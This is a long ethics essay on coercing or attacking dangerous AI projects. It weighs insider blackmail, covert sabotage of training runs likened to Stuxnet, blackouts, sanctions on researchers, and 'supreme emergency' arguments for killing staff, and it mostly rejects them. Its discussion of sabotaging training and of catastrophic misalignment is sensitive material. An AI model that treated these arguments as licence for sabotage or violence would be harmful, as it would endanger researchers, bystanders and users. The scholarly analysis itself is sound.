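Blackmailing an insider takes away her privacy and much of her freedom to choose. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that insiders under threat could tamper with a model's training data or weights, or with a chip factory. A blackmailer picks his victim because she has access and something to hide, so she may be a junior technician with little responsibility for any danger the project poses. She cannot escape by leaving the project, because he needs her to stay.

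Blackmailing an insider can also get her killed. In August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist convicted of giving the Mossad information about a colleague who died in the June attacks. Nobody has shown that Vadi acted under threat, but a blackmailer can foresee that an insider's government may execute her too. Offering her money or asylum instead would at least leave her free to refuse.

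*Cyber sabotage* of a training run destroys a company's property, including weeks of computing time. On shared servers it may also destroy other customers' work. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, so a company may mistake sabotage for bad luck. A company that makes this mistake does not know that anyone wants it to stop, which means covert sabotage can delay a project but cannot persuade the company to give it up.

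*Cutting a site's power* puts more bystanders at risk than any of the measures above, unless the attacker can disconnect the data center alone. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. A longer blackout in winter could kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. A company might give in to the threat of a blackout, but its neighbors have no control over whether it does.

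### When pressure becomes a siege

The philosopher Joy Gordon argues in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine* that sanctions on a whole country are a modern form of siege. When an army starves a city, the young, the old and the sick die first, because the garrison takes what food there is. The besieger cannot call their deaths incidental, since he is counting on civilian suffering to make the city surrender. Gordon thinks broad sanctions work the same way and so violate the principle of discrimination, even in peacetime.

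Gordon's main example is Iraq in the 1990s, where she cites an estimate that sanctions had killed 237,000 children under five. Later surveys found no rise in child deaths on that scale. In 2017, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Iraq's government had manipulated the survey behind the best-known estimate, of 500,000 deaths. These findings weaken Gordon's case that the sanctions were disproportionate, but not her argument about discrimination, because a government that starves civilians to force a surrender is aiming at them even if few of them die.

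Gordon also answers Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, who think peacetime sanctions differ morally from a siege. They argue that sanctions are an alternative to war, that citizens may share responsibility for their government's policy, and that exemptions for humanitarian goods can limit the suffering. They compare war to the death penalty and sanctions to seizing someone's assets in a civil case. Gordon replies that the harm depends on how much the person has left. Losing $1,000 would annoy a professional with $50,000 in stocks, but it could leave a poor family without heating for the winter. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a response to Gordon's work, argues that the suffering comes from badly designed sanctions and that sanctions are not wrong in themselves.

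Her objection is strongest against measures that work by making civilians suffer. A blackout meant to turn a town against its data center would be such a measure, a siege on a small scale. Chip controls would work just as well if no ordinary person noticed them, because they deny a project something it needs. Refusing to sell chips also violates no general duty, unlike shooting people. This defense fails if all sellers withhold something people need to live, as when every pharmacy in a town refuses insulin to a diabetic, but few people need an AI chip to survive.

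Cécile Fabre defends some economic coercion in *Economic Statecraft* (2018). She accepts that sanctions interfere with people's freedom to trade, but thinks protecting human rights can justify them. On her view, people who take part in serious violations can lose their claim to trade freely, while harm to everyone else has to be proportionate. Her argument could justify sanctions on an AI company that knowingly exposes the public to a grave danger. But sanctions are easier to justify against a government that is already torturing prisoners than against a company whose product might prove catastrophic, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

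Michael Gross and Tamar Meisels, who disagree about assassination, edited *Soft War* (2017), a collection on unarmed methods of conflict. They argue that nonlethal measures may target some civilians whom lethal force may not, if the harm is proportionate to what those civilians contribute to a war. For example, an enemy may not bomb the home of a banker who moves money for an army, but it might freeze his accounts or disable his bank's computers. The same argument could allow a state to put pressure on the staff of a military AI project, who would still be immune from attack.

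One objection is that a nonlethal method can still kill, as a blackout does when it stops a patient's ventilator. Because mild measures seem harmless, governments may also use them more freely and against many more people. McMahan's critics say it is hard to measure a soldier's contribution, and an outsider will find it just as hard to measure a banker's or a researcher's. Gross and Meisels have a partial answer to this last problem, which is that a government can return wrongly frozen money with interest. That answer does not work for a blackout that has killed someone, or for blackmail, since nobody can make an exposed secret private again.

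### Stuxnet and a training run

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010. News reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted making it. Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, where centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm spread through USB sticks and local networks.

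By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. On almost all of them it did little except copy itself. Its destructive code ran only if it found Siemens controllers connected to a particular arrangement of motor drives running at the speeds that centrifuges need. The code then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings. David Albright's institute estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

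Stuxnet therefore spread indiscriminately but was very selective in what it damaged. The damage matters more morally, but the spread also did some harm. If cleaning each of the 40,000 infected machines outside Iran took an hour, their owners lost about 20 years of one person's working time. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, had no comparable check on its target. It entered Ukraine through accounting software, then wrecked computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

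A training run would be harder for a worm to single out than a centrifuge hall. Few factories run motors the way an enrichment plant does, but a frontier model may train on the same kinds of chips and software as a hospital's program for reading scans. The worm could look for a job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but some scientific simulations do that too. If it corrupted software shared by every customer on the servers, it would damage all their work, and they might not notice. Unlike a broken centrifuge, a scan-reading program with slightly wrong numbers keeps running, and doctors may believe its results.

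A sabotaged model could also harm people outside the company that trained it. Stuxnet's broken centrifuges stayed at Natanz, but a company might unknowingly sell a flawed model to thousands of customers. An attack meant to make the model less capable could also make it less reliable at refusing dangerous requests. Halting the training run openly would be safer for users, because the company would know not to trust the result. But Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because such attacks cause little diplomatic trouble, so a government may prefer the method that is riskier for the public.

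They also want rivals to accept inspections, so that states can distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only run consumer services. Inspections could help an attacker avoid targeting the wrong site, but at a site that does both kinds of work, the attacker would still need a way to affect only the dangerous work.

### From a sanctions list to a death

Sanctions on individuals avoid many of these problems, but they make a person's name public. In September 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, complained about this to the IAEA's General Conference. Tobey, who noted that the translation was poor, understood him to mean that sanctions documents had named the three scientists killed since January 2010. In the official record from the IAEA (2011), however, Abbasi names the three dead men, then says that "others on the assassination list" appeared with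 their addresses in UN and EU sanctions lists.

None of the three dead scientists is among the 43 individuals on the UN list, which is consistent with the official record. This version of the list dates from 2025, but Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency says it restores the people listed before July 2015. Its old reference numbers have no gaps, which suggests that the UN had not removed anyone in the meantime. The Council of the European Union added names of its own, so the UN list alone does not rule out that the EU listed one or more of the three.

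The UN list offers little support for Abbasi's claim about addresses, since the only individual whose address it gives is the chairman of a bank. But he had reason to worry about the names. The UN listed him and Fakhrizadeh on the same day in March 2007, and the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 423/2007* (2007) described him as working closely with Fakhrizadeh. A bomb wounded Abbasi in November 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025.

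Iran did not make this complaint at first. Its Permanent Representative to the United Nations condemned the attack on Abbasi in *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010* (2010) without mentioning sanctions lists. By November 2011, Iran was also accusing the IAEA of endangering scientists by naming them in a report on Iran's nuclear program, according to *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011).

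In a more recent case, the killing came much sooner after the sanctions. On 12 May 2025, the U.S. State Department announced in *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* that it was sanctioning three Iranians with ties to SPND to "delay and degrade" the organization's weapons research. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber came under American sanctions that month, according to a Times of Israel report archived by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Six weeks after the announcement, Israel killed him and, according to Airwars, two of his daughters.

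The timing does not prove that the sanctions led Israel to Seddighi Saber, since Israeli analysts had compiled their own list of scientists. A sanctions listing could still make a killing easier to defend, because a government has already declared the person's work dangerous.

A public sanctions list of AI researchers might be more useful to a private attacker than to a government, because a private attacker has no intelligence service to find names. After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, a government considering sanctions would have to take that risk seriously. It could sanction a company instead of its staff, or leave home addresses off the list and promptly remove people who quit. But it could not easily keep the names secret, because banks need to know whose accounts to freeze.

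### What must fail before force

Before a government uses force, necessity requires it to have good evidence that no less harmful measure would stop the project in time. The government does not have to try every such measure first. If a training run will finish in a week, for example, it need not spend a year on sanctions.

Before considering force, a government would therefore have to rule out an agreement on limits and inspections, chip controls, sanctions on the company, offers to hire its key staff away, and a cyber operation that halts the training run without disrupting the data center's other customers. It would not have to blackmail a technician or cut off a town's power first, because those measures can harm innocent people as badly as force does. A winter blackout that kills six residents harms civilians more than a missile that destroys an empty server hall, unless the missile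 starts a war.

A government also cannot claim that sanctions have failed if it never gave them a fair chance to work. A company has little reason to stop if nobody has told it what would end the sanctions, or if it expects them to continue whatever it does, so its refusal reflects the government's terms more than its own determination.

Even when coercion short of killing fails, the failure does not make anyone a legitimate target who was not one before. Suppose police surround an armed man who is threatening a hostage in a rented flat. They negotiate and cut off his electricity, but he still will not come out. They might have to shoot him to save the hostage, but they may not shoot his landlord, even if they think the shock would make him surrender.

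The failure of sanctions on an AI company can help show that force is necessary. But it does not mean that the company's researchers are taking part in hostilities or are responsible for an unjust threat, or that its data center is a military objective.

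## Whether the risk of catastrophe can override immunity

A government might accept that an AI company's researchers are civilians who have kept all their moral rights, and still argue for killing them. It could say that if their project might kill everyone on Earth, the rule protecting a few dozen people must be overridden, because the rule exists to protect civilians and extinction would kill every civilian, including the researchers and their children.

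The argument from catastrophe can persuade even people who normally refuse to sacrifice one person to save others. Someone who would never let a surgeon kill one patient to save five might hesitate to forbid the killing if it would save a country.

### Supreme emergency

The best-known defense of such an exception is Walzer's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state may attack innocent people in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", and the state must have no other way to save itself. A terrible but distant danger does not qualify, nor does an imminent defeat in which a country would lose only a province or some money.

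Walzer's example is Britain after the fall of France in June 1940, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and at night their crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that, of the planes that attacked their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. By then the government had told crews to aim at city centers. Walzer thinks the decision could be justified, because a Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil and seemed close. He describes the decision as a wager of a definite crime against that evil.

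In Walzer's view, the emergency that excused bombing German cities was over by the summer of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany. Britain kept bombing cities until the spring of 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans he counts as killed died after the emergency had ended.

Walzer thinks the bombing was a crime even though the emergency made it necessary. In his view, the victims kept their rights, and the leaders who ordered their deaths were guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* discusses his view as part of a long tradition about leaders who do wrong for a greater good. The philosopher Brian Orend regards such cases as tragedies in which every choice is wrong. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects the exception altogether.

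Human extinction would be worse than the disaster Walzer had in mind, so it easily meets his condition about the kind of danger. Unlike the Nazis, most AI developers do not mean to conquer and kill. But if a state may override the rights of innocent people to escape conquest, it is hard to see why it could never do so to escape an accident that would kill just as many.

The law contains no clear exception that lets the risk of catastrophe override civilian immunity. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. But in the same opinion, the court said that states "must never make civilians the object of attack".

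### How much harm is enough

Walzer's doctrine is a form of threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless the harm they would prevent reaches a certain level. For example, killing an innocent person to save five others would be wrong, but killing her to save a million might be permissible. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, cites Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" as a discussion of the idea.

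Critics ask why a million deaths should be enough to override immunity if 999,999 are not. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. For AI, it matters more whether a small chance of preventing an enormous harm can meet the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a million lives. A one-in-8,000 chance of saving eight billion people would also save a million lives on average. If that were enough, governments could find similar chances in many virus laboratories and nuclear command posts, and the exception would no longer be rare. The exception is more plausible if it applies only when the catastrophe will probably happen and the killing will probably stop it.

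In *Failures of Just War Theory* (2004), Frances Kamm argues against an absolute ban on intending harm. She thinks a person may kill a psychotic child who would otherwise kill him, and that a country fighting a just war may kill retired enemy leaders who unjustly started the war, to frighten the enemy into surrendering. These examples are good reasons to doubt an absolute ban. But the child poses a threat and the leaders caused one, so the examples do not show that a state may kill someone who has done neither.

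Tony Coady objects to making an exception for states in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004). Crooked Timber's *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* explains that Coady defines terrorism as organized violence against noncombatants. The British bombing of German cities was terrorism by that definition. If Britain's danger excused it, a rebel group facing annihilation could claim the same excuse. Coady would rather condemn both than excuse both, partly because desperate people would abuse the exception.

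Churchill's first use of the phrase supports him. In December 1939 Churchill invoked "supreme emergency" to argue for mining neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's iron ore. Walzer thinks Britain was not yet in such an emergency. He also thinks that months of British planning helped to provoke the German invasion of April 1940, which left Norway occupied and Germany still supplied with ore.

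William Lund defends Walzer's supreme emergency exception in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011). He argues that it is narrow, because it covers only nations that are fighting a just war and cannot otherwise avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Few terrorists could meet that test. Igor Primoratz finds Walzer's version too vague and also objects to Coady's alternative. He proposes a much less permissive exception in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Schwenkenbecher also criticizes Walzer's account but defends an exemption in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (2009).

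A strict test that applied to everyone would answer Coady's charge of inconsistency. It would do less to prevent abuse, because frightened people would still apply it, and Tobey remarked, in discussing nuclear scientists, that fear of annihilation silences doubt. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the possibility that an enemy could invoke the exception too. If two rival states each believed the other's AI project would end in disaster, each could sincerely claim a right to kill the other's researchers.

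A state that is itself racing to build superintelligence has an even weaker claim. Walzer makes a similar point about Hiroshima. American leaders said the atomic bomb had prevented a much longer slaughter, but the United States itself planned to carry out much of that slaughter to force an unconditional surrender. He thinks it should have tried to negotiate first. Likewise, a state with its own project can reduce the danger by offering to stop, and until it has made that offer, it cannot plead that it has no choice.

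### Eight million expected lives

The simplest argument for an exception compares expected deaths. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth. On average, it would save eight million lives. Almost any strike on a laboratory or data center would kill far fewer people, so someone who judges only by expected deaths should approve it.

The figure of one in a thousand needs to be justified, however. It combines the chance that the project would cause a catastrophe with the chance that the strike would prevent it, and it leaves out any new danger the strike creates. The numbers below are also invented, and they exclude deaths in the strike itself.

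| Chance the project would kill everyone | Chance the strike would prevent this | New danger from the strike | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | None | 8 million lives saved |
| 0.1% | 1% | None | 80,000 lives saved |
| 10% | 0.01% | None | 80,000 lives saved |
| 10% | 1% | 1% chance of a war that kills 1 billion | 2 million lives lost |

The attacker's fear of the project and confidence in the strike are the same in the last row as in the first, but a small risk of a large war is enough to reverse the result.

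Experts disagree about the first column by much more than a factor of a hundred. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die, and Yudkowsky still held that view in 2026. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, call catastrophic misalignment (AI that pursues disastrous goals of its own) by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and deny that anyone has a sound basis for estimating its probability. The *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly a hundred experts wrote for 30 governments in January 2025, found that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest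 risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

The disagreement may reflect different ideas of what AI is. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. More evidence might not quickly lead the two groups to agree.

These estimates concern AI in general, and Amodei's covers bad outcomes short of extinction. A government would need an estimate for the particular project it means to attack. If the overall risk is 25 percent and ten projects share it, the risk from any one of them could be much smaller. To estimate that risk, the government would probably have to rely on secret intelligence about work that even the developers do not fully understand.

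Well-informed people have misjudged such a danger before. Refugee scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Einstein later said that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail. The fear was reasonable given what the scientists knew, but by the time they learned, in November 1944, that the Germans had made little progress, the American bomb was nearly finished.

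The second estimate is doubtful because a project can replace its staff and rebuild its machines, and the third because the survivors may work more secretly or hastily. Walzer declined to quantify Britain's wager, writing that he had "no clear notion" of the probabilities. A government deciding whether to kill AI researchers would know even less, since Britain had at least seen what Hitler's armies did to the countries they conquered.

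### From the scientists to their families

The arithmetic also sets almost no limit on whom a state may kill. It favors a strike that saves eight million lives in expectation even if the strike kills seven million innocent people, whoever they are.

David Garren, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, raises a similar objection in *Science Under the Gun* (2016). He was answering Walzer's separate argument that a state may use limited force, short of war, against a brutal regime before any attack is imminent. If that argument justifies killing nuclear scientists, he asks, why would it not justify killing their wives and children, provided that this would deter the program? He asks the same about the construction workers who build the laboratories and about students who plan to become nuclear scientists. One of the Iranians killed in 2011 was still working on his doctorate.

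The necessity requirement, which permits only the least harmful effective means, would not limit attacks to researchers. If killing ten researchers would end a project, but killing one relative would frighten all ten into resigning, necessity would favor killing the relative because only one person would die. Yet Lazar treats it as one of our most certain moral judgments that nobody may intentionally kill children to coerce their government.

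A limit based on liability would protect researchers' families, because a researcher may bear some responsibility for a threat but her son bears none. A government that appeals to catastrophe cannot rely on this limit, because it has already claimed that it may kill people who are not liable. It needs the exception only if the researchers are innocent, and in that case it cannot say that innocence protects their children.

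A defender could instead set a higher threshold for children than for people who contribute to the danger. This would matter if a thousand lives were at stake, but the loss of eight billion would exceed any threshold a defender is likely to propose.

The philosopher Warren Quinn drew a distinction that might work better. Killing someone who contributes to a danger removes her contribution, whereas killing her child uses the child to frighten others. Quinn thought using people this way was especially hard to justify. His distinction would protect the families, but not necessarily the builders or the students, because killing them also removes something the project needs. Anyone who relies on Walzer's example also cannot use the distinction, because Britain bombed German cities largely to break the morale of the people who lived in them.

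Someone might accept all this and still say that even a child's death would be justified if extinction were truly at stake. That position is consistent, but it makes everyone's protection depend on the three estimates.

### Whether a preventive attack can wait for an imminent danger

Read plainly, Walzer's condition of imminence rules out nearly all preventive coercion, however terrible the danger. Garren would rule it out too, because he allows a state to use force first only when the threat is "instant, overwhelming", as US Secretary of State Daniel Webster put it in 1842.

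Advocates of early action reply that this leaves no time, because a superintelligence might be impossible to stop by the time anyone could see that it was dangerous. They argue that the time to act is while the harm can still be prevented, as with rabies. A vaccine can save someone who has been bitten, but almost nobody survives once symptoms appear, so doctors have to treat before knowing whether the patient is infected.

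The reply is good, and Walzer partly accepts it for decisions about going to war. He defends Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, although he doubts that Egypt meant to start the fighting. Egypt had massed its army on the border, and its president had said that his goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. Israel depended on reservists whom it could not keep mobilized for long, so it grew weaker as it waited. But Israel's first targets were military, and Walzer requires much stronger justification before a state may attack civilians.

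Even so, replacing the last minute with the last chance weakens a safeguard. Other people can usually see an imminent danger, so requiring imminence gives them some protection against a government's mistakes and lies. Doctors treat a bite early because many earlier patients have shown what rabies does, and because the treatment harms nobody else. No one has a comparable record for superintelligence. A government can also mistake an early chance for its last one. Garren cites a report that for several years Iran had been said to be one, two or three years from being able to build a bomb, and an attacker who acted on the first warning would have thought he was just in time.

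A last-chance test would count against killing AI researchers in particular, because the exception would be easiest to claim when killing them would achieve least. Their deaths would slow a project most in its early years, while they are still inventing its methods, but at that stage the state has many other chances to stop it. In the final weeks of a training run, the state might have no other chance. Cutting the power would stop the run then, but killing its designers might not, because the chips can keep working without most of the staff.

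If someone were about to switch on a system that he knew would kill people, and only force could stop him in time, the state could use force to defend others without overriding an innocent person's rights, because he would be responsible for an imminent threat.

### What an exception would allow against equipment and people

During the Great Fire of London in 1666, the authorities blew up houses to create gaps that the flames could not cross. The owners lost their homes though they had done nothing wrong. Most people would accept that decision, since a city can replace a house, but nobody would think that the fire gave the authorities the right to kill the owners.

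An empty data center is more like those houses than like the people who work in it. Destroying it violates property rights, which a much smaller danger can outweigh, and its owner can be compensated if the attacker turns out to be wrong. Destroying equipment might therefore be morally justified if a catastrophe were reasonably likely and milder measures had failed. The attack would still be unlawful unless the building was a military objective, and it could start a war, so the last row of the table applies to empty buildings too.

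An attack that would also kill a few guards needs a stronger justification than an attack on an empty building. An attack that succeeds only if it kills the staff needs the strongest justification and would have to satisfy Walzer's conditions in full.

Killing the staff is unnecessary if destroying the machines would prevent the catastrophe. If destroying the machines would fail because other people elsewhere could carry on the work, killing the staff would usually fail for the same reason.

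Killing might still succeed where bombing would not if only a handful of people knew a method for running a dangerous system on ordinary computers. The attacker would have to be sure that the method worked, that it would lead to catastrophe, and that no copy of it survived in a notebook or on a server. To be sure of the first two, his own experts would need to understand the method quite well, so the people he wanted to kill would no longer be the only ones who knew it.
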